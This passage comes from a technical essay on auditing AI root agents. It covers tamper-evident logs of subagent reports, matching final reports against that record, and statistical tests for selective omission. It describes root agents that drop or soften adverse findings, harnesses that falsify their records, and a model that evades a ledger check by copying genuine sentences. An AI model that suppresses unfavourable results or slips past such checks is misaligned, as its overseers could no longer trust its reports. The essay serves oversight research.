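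| Subagent's model, tools and settings | System | Model version, database access, 30-minute limit |
| Rerun of an earlier assignment | System | No |
| Status | System | Returned at 09:31:40 without error |
| Subagent report | Subagent; the system stores it on arrival | "Finished on time. 40 records missing." |
| Disposition | Root agent | Discarded |
| Reason | Root agent | "Compared the copy with an outdated original" |
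| Place in the final report | Root agent | None |

The counts can then go into a flow table. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, use a flow diagram for this purpose. It gives the number of studies the reviewers found, how many they excluded and for what reasons, and how many remained. In the migration example, suppose that the root agent gave a reason for discarding one report of lost records and said nothing about the other two:

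| Stage | All checks | Clean | Lost records |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Assignments registered | 12 | | |
| Failed or cancelled | 0 | | |
| Reports stored | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Used or merged | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Discarded with a reason | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No disposition | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last three rows must add up to the number of reports stored. An ordinary program can verify this without interpreting the reports, although someone still has to sort them into clean and adverse. If the system printed the table under the final report, even a user with no access to the record would see that there were twelve checks and that two were unexplained.

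### Hash chains

The flow table is only as reliable as the entries behind it. A root agent with command-line access may be able to edit the files that store the reports. The simplest protection is to store the record under an account that the root agent cannot use. A hash chain also makes later changes visible.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the digest before it:

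$$L_i = H(L_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $\|$ joins two texts, and $H$ is the hash function. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security system for robots, uses a longer version of this formula to log each decision to accept an action, reject it, or require approval for it.

Suppose someone changes entry 11 from "40 records missing" to "0 records missing". The digest of entry 11 changes, so it no longer matches the one that went into entry 12. *VCT* (2026) relies on the same mismatch to detect changes in transcripts of conversations with language models.

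A forger can get around this by recalculating the digests of entries 11 and 12, which takes a fraction of a second. The chain then looks intact, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final digest could detect the change. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a hash chain does not stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new one. It proposes periodically signing the latest digest or depositing it with a separate trusted service. Whatever the system logs after the last deposit remains at risk, so a high-risk system may deposit the digest after every privileged action.

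A root agent's system could make its first deposit after registering a batch of assignments and before any report arrives. This would fix the number of checks before anyone knew the results. A second deposit, just before the root agent starts the final report, would fix the contents of the subagent reports.

Messages from subagents that work in parallel are harder to record in one chain because they have no single natural order. *VCT* handles a similar problem, conversations that branch, by committing a separate final digest for each branch. A system with subagents could likewise keep one chain per subagent and add the last digest of each to a main chain.

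### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

To check that one entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Suppose the log holds eight subagent reports. The system hashes each report, then joins the eight digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four digests. It repeats this to get two digests and then a single top digest, which it publishes.

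To prove that report 3 is in the log, the system gives the auditor the digests of report 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes report 3, combines the result with each of those digests in turn and compares the outcome with the published top digest. If they match, report 3 is in the log in exactly that form. The auditor doesn't need to see any other report, which helps when the others contain private information.

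Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$ digests. *Right to History* (2026) cites a calculation by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kilobytes. A similar proof can show that a newer version of the log contains all of an older one, unchanged.

Certificate Transparency has used this method on a large scale for years. Websites prove their identity with certificates from certificate authorities, and a wrongly issued certificate can let an attacker impersonate a site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public Merkle-tree logs that can only grow, so site owners can look for certificates they never requested. According to *Right to History*, the system now protects billions of certificates.

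Merkle trees alone could not have achieved this, because they cannot force an authority to log a certificate. Major browsers push authorities to do so by rejecting certificates that lack evidence of logging. A record of subagents needs the same kind of enforcement, so in the procedure above, an assignment cannot run until the system has registered it. *Right to History* proposes a log of this type for the actions an agent takes on a computer.

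### Who writes the record

A log can pass an integrity check and still contain false entries. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with harnesses, the programs that call tools on a model's behalf and record what happened. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

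The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum. A language model made these judgments, but a model from another company also found no framework that passed.

The harness can keep an independent record of what the subagents reported, as long as the root agent cannot edit the harness or its files. Unlike the root agent, which is a language model, the harness is ordinary software that can log every report regardless of its conclusion.

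But harnesses also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a related problem left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. If an orchestrator's harness handled requests for subagents this way, some would go unrecorded.

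Careful reading does not reliably reveal such problems. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and tested three AI examiners on the altered copies and the originals. The examiner that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human annotators, judged by majority vote, did worse, flagging 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Another AI examiner flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

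A second record, or ledger, kept outside the harness did work. All traffic between the harness and the model passed through a separate program that logged every request and reply. Another log listed the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find events missing from the record and entries that had no match in the ledger, which meant they had been invented or rewritten.

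In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the rules before any of the runs, and the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or rewritten text in the 84 unaltered records, though it did detect SWE-agent's real omissions. In an earlier test on records in five formats, it detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's last tool output, which the harness never sends back to the model. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one.

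This design suits a root agent because an assignment normally reaches a subagent as a request to a model, and the subagent's report comes back as the reply. The logging program would capture the number of assignments and the text of the reports without relying on the root agent or the harness. Its records can also be checked against the model provider's own copies. Dai and colleagues did this for all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. However, they tested coding tasks that took at most seven minutes and did not examine how an orchestrator treats its subagents' reports.

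One weakness they found would matter for subagents. The comparison checked whether the ledger contained a sentence, but not how many times. They gave a model the rules and asked it to insert false text that would escape detection, in two rounds of 50 attempts each. Across both rounds, the original rules caught all 65 attempts with newly written text but missed all 35 in which the model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. In the migration example, the nine clean reports might be almost identical, so a forged tenth could pass as genuine. By the second round, the researchers had fixed the problem by letting each ledger entry match only one entry in the record. This stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in that round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

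### What current tools store

Many developers already trace their agents with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. It describes each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking one. The fields for invoking an agent include its name and identifier, the model, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. The span must also include the type of error if the operation ended in one.

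The error field would resolve much of the ambiguity in Dye's model, because it shows whether a check crashed or finished. By default, though, the trace does not record what the check found. The fields for the agent's instructions and the messages it received are opt-in. No other field for invoking an agent records what the caller did with the answer. A default trace of the migration example could therefore show that twelve subagents ran without errors, but not that three reported lost records or that the root agent discarded their reports.

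OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). They standardise field names but don't cover secure storage, so a developer has to protect the record separately.

W3C PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a better fit for dispositions. It represents history as a network of entities (such as documents), the activities that produced them and the agents responsible. One type of link records that one entity was derived from another. In the migration example, nine subagent reports would have such a link to the final report and three would have none, so the omissions would be visible in the network. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds AI agents, their prompts and the models' responses. However, if the root agent writes the links,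 it could falsely claim to have derived its conclusion from all twelve reports, so someone would still need to compare the texts.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's products already save subagent histories that contain more of the text. A developer can build most of the record from these histories, but has to add the dispositions and move the record to a place the root agent cannot reach.

### Logging duties in the European Union

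The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

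*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, in particular data protection law, provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

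Even then, the Act will not guarantee the record that an investigator needs. Article 12 does not mention subagents or require that logs be protected against alteration, and it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. An investigator could argue that a discarded warning is an event relevant to identifying risk, but the text could also be read as requiring a developer to log only that a subagent ran. A root agent that plans a database migration would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

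### What a complete record leaves out

The system will preserve a subagent's report even if the report is false. In the migration example, a subagent that never opened its sample could still write "no records lost". The agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* often did much the same. To catch such a report, the record would need to include the subagent's tool calls as well as its final message. It should also include the root agent's own tool calls, because a check that the root agent runs itself produces no subagent report. The record will still have no entry for assignments that the root agent never makes.

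Keeping all this takes storage space. In one test, Dai and colleagues needed a ledger at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The version they stored was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each rewrite. The extra space hardly matters for a few short reports, but a system with hundreds of subagents, each with a long history of tool calls, produces far more text.

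A log that nobody can alter can create a privacy problem. A subagent that finds missing customer records may name the customers in its report, and the log will keep those names. Hash chains and Merkle trees protect the log from changes but don't limit who can read it. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only the evidence that an investigation requires.

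One compromise is to delete the full text of the reports after a set period but keep their digests, the dispositions and the flow table, provided that none of these identifies anyone. Investigators could then check whether the root agent was right to discard a report only if someone had kept a copy, which they could verify against the digest. They would still know how many checks the root agent had ordered, how many had returned and how many it had left out.

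## Comparing the final report with the record

If the record is secure, an investigator can compare the subagent reports with the final report and look for omissions. Researchers have compared scientific records with publications in the same way for decades.

### Four comparisons in science

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, started from the files of the US drug regulator, the FDA. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse it, and hand over the raw data afterwards. The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial, matching on details such as the dose, the number of patients and the lead investigator, and wrote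 to the manufacturer if they found none. Few articles named a main outcome, so the researchers used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

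In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) seemed positive, whereas the FDA considered 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Counting the missing trials would have revealed the 22 without an article but not the 11 with a misleading one. Nine of those 11 articles left out the failed main outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

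The problem has since shrunk. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. The improvement followed new rules on registering trials and reporting their results, but a comparison of so few trials can't show that the rules caused it.

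In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for omissions in published trials by comparing the articles with the research plans that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They sorted 3,736 outcomes from 102 trials into four levels of reporting. A full report gave enough data for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. A partial report gave some of those data, and a qualitative report gave little more than whether the result was statistically significant. For an unreported outcome, the articles gave no results.

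In the median trial, half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes were not fully reported. The odds of full reporting were higher for statistically significant outcomes than for nonsignificant ones, by a factor of 2.4 for benefits and 4.7 for harms. However, Chan and colleagues left 22% of benefit outcomes and 36% of harm outcomes out of this comparison because they couldn't find out whether the results were significant. A record of subagent reports avoids this problem because it contains the omitted results.

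The researchers also asked the people who had run the trials whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 wrongly said no. When they later explained why they had omitted outcomes on benefits, they cited a lack of statistical significance and a lack of space, each in 7 of 23 trials.

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examines 221 survey experiments of similar quality from a single American funding programme. Every proposal had passed a competitive review, nearly all the experiments used the same survey firm, and the programme required samples large enough to detect an effect. About 60% of the experiments that supported their authors' hypotheses were published, compared with 20% of those that did not. The selection ratio is therefore about one third, and differences in research quality are less likely to explain it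 than they are to explain the ratio for antidepressants.

Researchers did most of the selecting themselves by never writing up 65% of the null results, meaning those that failed to support the hypotheses. Among the experiments they did write up, the result had no significant effect on publication. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had abandoned a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A root agent that reruns a failed check until it passes would produce a similar record.

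The fourth study, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, as they appeared. For each trial, a researcher listed the outcomes in the plan that predated it, or in the public registry if no such plan was available, and then searched the article for each one. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. They counted a change as correct if the article declared it, since trialists often have good reasons to change a plan. The articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

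The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Both said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their articles included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the documents, but each comparison had taken the researchers between one and seven hours.

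These discrepancies do not by themselves show bias, because Goldacre and colleagues counted every departure from the plan, whichever result it favoured. But the journals' excuse of limited space suggests a test for root agents. If a root agent's report omits a serious adverse finding, supposedly for lack of space, it should also omit trivial favourable ones.

### Why the check must start from the record

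Most checks on AI-written reports start from the report. The checker takes each sentence and looks for evidence to support it, as Hirsch and colleagues did with deep-research systems. If $S$ is the set of findings in the final report and $R$ is the set of findings in the record, this check tests whether

$$S \subseteq R$$

that is, whether everything in the final report is also in the record. The omitted findings are those in the record but not in the final report:

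$$R \setminus S$$

Even an empty final report would pass the first test, so to detect omissions, the checker has to start with the subagent reports and search the final report for each finding.

The usual check is still worth running, because it can catch claims that the root agent invented. An investigator needs both.

### A matching procedure for agents

The procedure proposed below adapts these studies' methods to a root agent. No known study has tested it as a whole.

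1. Split each subagent report into findings, using the same rule for every report. "Finished on time. 40 records missing." contains two.
2. Rate the importance and direction of each finding without looking at the final report.
3. Search the final report for each finding separately, and copy out the passage that comes closest to it.
4. Label the finding as reported, softened, omitted or contradicted.
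5. Have a second checker look again for every finding labelled omitted.

The rule for splitting reports into findings affects the count. If a checker divides each alarming report into five findings but treats each clean report as one, the adverse findings will include many small details that any summary would drop, and the selection ratio will look worse than it should.

The second step prevents the final report from influencing the ratings. A rater who has read that the migration is safe may treat 40 missing records as a minor detail. At this stage the rater can't label findings as favourable or adverse, because those labels depend on the report's conclusion. The rater can instead record which answer to the user's question each finding supports, such as "move" or "do not move". Those answers determine the labels once the conclusion is known.

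Raters also need written criteria for importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of clinical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade how serious it would be to omit various facts. Without written criteria, the models' agreement had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts. When those two disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade.

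The four labels resemble the levels that Chan and colleagues used, with one addition:

| Label | What the final report does with the finding | Nearest level for trial outcomes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reported | States it at full strength, with any number that matters | Full |
| Softened | Mentions it in a weaker or vaguer form | Partial or qualitative |
| Omitted | Contains nothing that conveys it | Unreported |
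| Contradicted | States something incompatible with it | None |

One sentence can report several findings. "Three of the twelve checks lost records" reports all three losses, though not their size. "The great majority of checks passed" softens them. A finding also counts as reported if the final report describes it and explains why the root agent rejected it, as *COMPare* accepted declared changes. If the root agent gave its reason only in the record, the finding counts as omitted, because the reader never learned of it.

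The search can't rely on matching words. Goldacre and colleagues know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified, and both times they had missed an outcome that the article described in very different terms. The same words can also refer to different results. Editors at the *New England Journal* insisted that one article had reported a planned measurement of a virus at week 4, but the plan meant four weeks after treatment ended, and the article gave the result for the fourth week of treatment. Similarly, a final report that mentions "40 records" may mean a different sample.

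### The three adverse reports in the migration example

In the original example, the final report mentions only the nine clean checks and omits all three reports of lost records. A more skilful final report would be harder to judge. Suppose it reads: "All checks finished on time. Some samples showed minor discrepancies. Repeat runs lost no records. The company can go ahead." The table, whose entries are all invented, applies the procedure to the three adverse reports.

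| Assignment | Finding in the subagent report | Answer it supports | Importance | Closest passage in the final report | Label |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 12 records missing, all from closed accounts | Do not move | Critical | "Some samples showed minor discrepancies" | Softened |
| 7 | 3 records missing again in a repeat run | Do not move | Critical | "Repeat runs lost no records" | Contradicted |
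| 11 | Finished on time | Move | Minor | "All checks finished on time" | Reported |
| 11 | 40 records missing | Do not move | Critical | None | Omitted |

The final report uses something from each of the three subagent reports, so counting missing reports would not reveal a problem. But it includes the minor favourable finding and states none of the three critical ones plainly. The inclusion rate for these adverse findings is 0 out of 3 if only "reported" counts, or 1 out of 3 if "softened" also counts. An investigator should choose a definition before looking at the results, or report both rates.

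The passage for assignment 4 could arguably also refer to assignment 11, since "some samples" is plural. The investigator needs a rule for such cases, and one option is to give the root agent the benefit of the doubt and label both findings softened. This makes any remaining evidence of suppression more convincing.

If report 11 did rely on an outdated original, as the root agent said when discarding it, the 40 missing records should not count towards the selection ratio. The investigator must then also remove any clean reports with the same fault.

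### Can a language model do the matching?

People can easily check twelve short reports, but with hundreds of subagents, a language model would have to do most of the checking. Language models have been notably poor at noticing what is missing.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *AbsenceBench*, with models that are now well out of date. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and proposed code changes, showed the models both versions, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which rewards finding the missing lines and penalises naming lines that are still there. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on code. When they inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

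The researchers suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input. A missing line leaves nothing in the edited text for the model to attend to. Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. An investigator can't add such markers to a final report without already knowing what the root agent left out.

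#### Omissions in clinical notes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' output, on a task much closer to checking a root agent. Each judge read a transcript of a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then scored a note like those that AI scribes draft from such conversations. For the main test, the researchers built 495 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one that either lacked one fact or contained one added or altered statement. A judge succeeded if it gave the flawed note the lower score, so guessing would succeed half the time.

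The eight designs succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but on only 50% to 63% of those with omissions. In practice, a judge would see a single note without the complete version to compare it with, which is even harder. The two designs that flagged the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had one, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Prompting the judges differently helped little. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one judge's instructions lowered the share of omissions it caught from 16% to 13%. Telling it to report omissions raised the share to 26%, but it wrongly flagged 12% of complete notes under every version of the instructions. Asking the same question eight times and combining the answers did not produce a usable judge, and neither did a program that searched automatically for better instructions.

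Changing the task did help. A model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checked whether each fact was in the note. This turns the search for something missing into a series of ordinary searches. On 151 of the pairs, which the researchers had held back for a final test, the success rate for omissions was 57% for a judge with an open question, 63% for a judge that also had a list of facts, and 79% when each fact got a separate verdict. The list therefore accounts for 6 of the 22 percentage points of improvement, and the separate verdicts for the other 16. This is the main reason the procedure above searches for findings one at a time.

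Averaging the verdicts would lose much of this gain, because one missing fact barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if it lacked any fact graded critical. With false alarms at about 2% for both methods, this rule caught 21% of the notes with omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 8%. An overall completeness score for a final report would have the same weakness.

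Even the best methods missed most omissions:

| Method | Omissions caught | Critical omissions caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Separate verdict on each fact, flag if a critical one is absent | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check each, with extra time to reason | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions and cost about a tenth as much for a consultation with one note. But it returned only a score, and someone investigating a root agent needs to know which fact is missing, which the other method did report. Extending that method's rule to less important facts raised its detection rate to 59%, but it then flagged 36% of complete notes, because good notes leave out many minor facts. Final reports also leave out minor facts, so an investigator who treats every omission as a warning will get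 mostly false alarms.

Both methods did worst when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but still appeared elsewhere. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the rule based on separate verdicts caught none. In the migration example, a final report might list only clean results but recommend "restoring the missing records afterwards". A judge that searches for the missing records will find them in the recommendation and may treat them as fully reported. Copying out the closest passage at least lets a person see how little the final report disclosed.

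These results may understate what a judge can do. Most of the tests gave the judge no reasoning budget, and a large one raised the success rate of one plain judge from 57% to 67%. With an ordinary prompt, a Gemini-family judge caught 19% to 21% of omissions and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of complete notes. No ordinary prompt did this well with the main GPT-family judge. With the more elaborate single prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 34% of omissions. More recent models may do better, and subagent reports should be easier to split into findings than a rambling conversation.

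An investigator can measure a judge's error rate as Fox and colleagues did, by deleting known findings from copies of a final report and counting how many deletions the judge misses. The investigator also needs to check the deletions, since 44% of the researchers' attempts to fully remove a fact failed, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

An inaccurate judge makes a selective root agent look fairer than it is. Suppose a root agent includes every favourable finding and no adverse ones, so its true selection ratio is 0. The judge catches 60% of omissions and wrongly labels 5% of included findings as omitted. The measured inclusion rate would be 40% for adverse findings and 95% for favourable ones, which gives a ratio of 0.42. An investigator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this if those rates are the same for adverse and favourable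 findings.

#### Changing the source instead of reading the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) tests whether a summary contains a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the summary becomes less likely, rather than by asking a model. For example, an investigator could change "40 records missing" to "2 records missing" in a stored subagent report. Given the altered source, a language model should assign a lower probability than before to a final report that mentions the 40 missing records, and about the same probability as before to one that omits them.

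For a summary $S$ made up of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the method first calculates the average log probability per token, given the source $X$:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_{<t}$ is everything before it. The method then repeats the calculation with the altered source $X'$ and takes the difference:

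$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

A small $\Delta$ suggests an omission. The summary stays the same throughout, and a model other than the one that wrote it can calculate the probabilities.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. With up to three alternative versions of each fact, the four models scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64, although several of the text-comparison methods were the researchers' own adaptations of published ones.

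Much of the signal came from wording. The score also changed when the researchers rephrased a fact without altering its meaning, such as by replacing "simple" with "straightforward". With a single altered version of each fact, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78, but it fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 after the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rephrasing. This is a serious weakness for checking a root agent, which normally rephrases its subagents' findings.

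The benchmark also mixes two of the four labels, because it counts some softened findings as omitted. In one pair, the full summary says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and the summary with the omission says "a large share". The method did best on quantities like this, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the reasons behind decisions. So it might help to detect when a final report has replaced "40 records missing" with something vaguer. Karkehabadi and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen the facts to test, so the method could at most support the third and fourth steps of the procedure.

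### Detection with and without the logs

Each of these tests gives the judge the source material. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much that access helps. They studied two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. One fault they looked for was post-hoc selection, in which a system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the one that did best.

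For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged every project twice. The first time it saw only the paper, and the second time it also saw the logs of the experiments and the code. The results for post-hoc selection were:

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Selective projects detected | 32% | 67% |
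| Other projects wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 53.5% | 70% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. Adding the logs and code more than doubled the share of selective projects it detected and barely increased false alarms. Across all four faults, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51% to 74%. Some of that improvement may be artificial, because the systems rarely or never committed two of the faults, data leakage and misuse of metrics, so the researchers had to insert examples by hand, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. The researchers supplied the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

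A false-alarm rate of 27% would be a problem in practice, where far fewer than half of all projects may be selective. If one project in ten were selective, the auditor would flag 6.7% of all projects correctly and 24.3% wrongly, so only about 22% of its flags would be correct. With the paper alone, 12.5% would be correct.

The auditor received all the material at once and had to decide whether the project had the fault, the kind of broad question that the judges of clinical notes handled badly. An auditor might do considerably better if it first listed every experiment in the logs and then looked for each one in the paper, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

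## Testing whether omissions favour one conclusion

Once each finding has a label and a direction, an investigator can test whether the root agent drops adverse findings more often than chance would explain. The tests below are standard statistical tests, but no known study has applied them to a root agent's omissions.

### Chance in a single run

In the original migration example, the root agent dropped three of twelve reports, and those three were the ones that reported lost records. Suppose it had picked three reports to drop at random. The number of ways to choose three from twelve is

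$$\binom{12}{3} = \frac{12 \times 11 \times 10}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 220$$

Only one of these choices consists of exactly the three adverse reports, so chance alone would produce this omission in one run in 220.

This calculation is a simple case of Fisher's exact test. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who devised it, explained the method with eight cups of tea, four of which had the milk poured in first. Someone who guesses will pick out the right four once in 70 attempts. In general, if the subagents return $F$ favourable and $A$ adverse findings and the root agent drops $D$ of them at random, the probability that exactly $d$ of the dropped findings are adverse is

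$$P(d) = \frac{\binom{A}{d}\binom{F}{D-d}}{\binom{A+F}{D}}$$

For the migration example, this gives:

| Adverse reports among the three dropped | Ways to choose them | Probability |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 84 | 38.2% |
| 1 | 108 | 49.1% |
| 2 | 27 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5% |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. If two of the three dropped reports had been adverse, the p-value would be 28 in 220, or about 13%, which is weak evidence.

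The test treats the number of dropped reports as fixed, so the investigator doesn't need to know the rate of ordinary loss. The p-value still depends on that number. If the root agent had dropped six reports, including all three adverse ones, the p-value would be 1 in 11. Some runs cannot give strong evidence. If only one report in twelve is adverse and it alone disappears, the p-value is 1 in 12, which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

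A p-value of 1 in 220 means that a root agent dropping reports at random would produce this pattern of omissions about once in 220 times. It is not the probability that the root agent is innocent. Even a good root agent doesn't drop reports at random, since it drops the weak ones.

### Tests chosen after the omission

The figure of 1 in 220 also holds only if the investigator chose the test before seeing which reports were missing. If a root agent dropped three reports at random in each of 1,000 runs like this one, it would drop exactly the three adverse ones in about four or five runs. A user who notices one of those runs and then does the calculation will still get 1 in 220, even though at least one such run was almost certain to occur among the 1,000.

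Investigators can also choose a pattern after seeing which reports are missing. The missing reports might have been the three longest, the last three to arrive or the three from the cheapest model. If there are ten unrelated patterns like these, the probability that at least one fits perfectly by chance is about 4.5%, ten times the probability for a single pattern.

Courts have faced the same problem. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes the trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. She was the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds against this happening by chance were 100 trillion to one. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed only that she had been there. A Californian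 couple once won two lotteries on the same day, at odds of one in 26 trillion by one estimate, and nobody seriously claimed that this proved fraud. Many people play lotteries, and many nurses work on wards where patients die, so even very unlikely coincidences can happen to someone.

*Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) examines the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who received a life sentence for murder before the courts declared her innocent in 2010.

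An investigator who notices a suspicious omission should test for the same pattern in other runs. Before looking at those runs, they should write down what counts as a finding, what counts as inclusion and which direction to test. If the root agent then drops exactly the three adverse reports in a new run, the correct p-value is 1 in 220. If it does so in two new runs, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 48,400.

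Fixing the rules in advance also limits what an agent can report. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a system for agents that analyse brain scans. It sets the reporting standard before anyone sees the results, and five checks written in ordinary code decide whether the agent may report a finding. When the researchers used the system to audit an existing agent, false support on specially designed control cases fell from 23% to 0%, and the agent kept all its supported claims that were also backed by the literature.

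### Many runs

One run contains too few findings to judge a root agent's habits reliably, so the investigator needs to pool many runs. Suppose a set of runs produces 600 favourable and 200 adverse findings. The root agent includes 540 of the favourable ones (90%) and 120 of the adverse ones (60%), which gives a selection ratio of 0.67.

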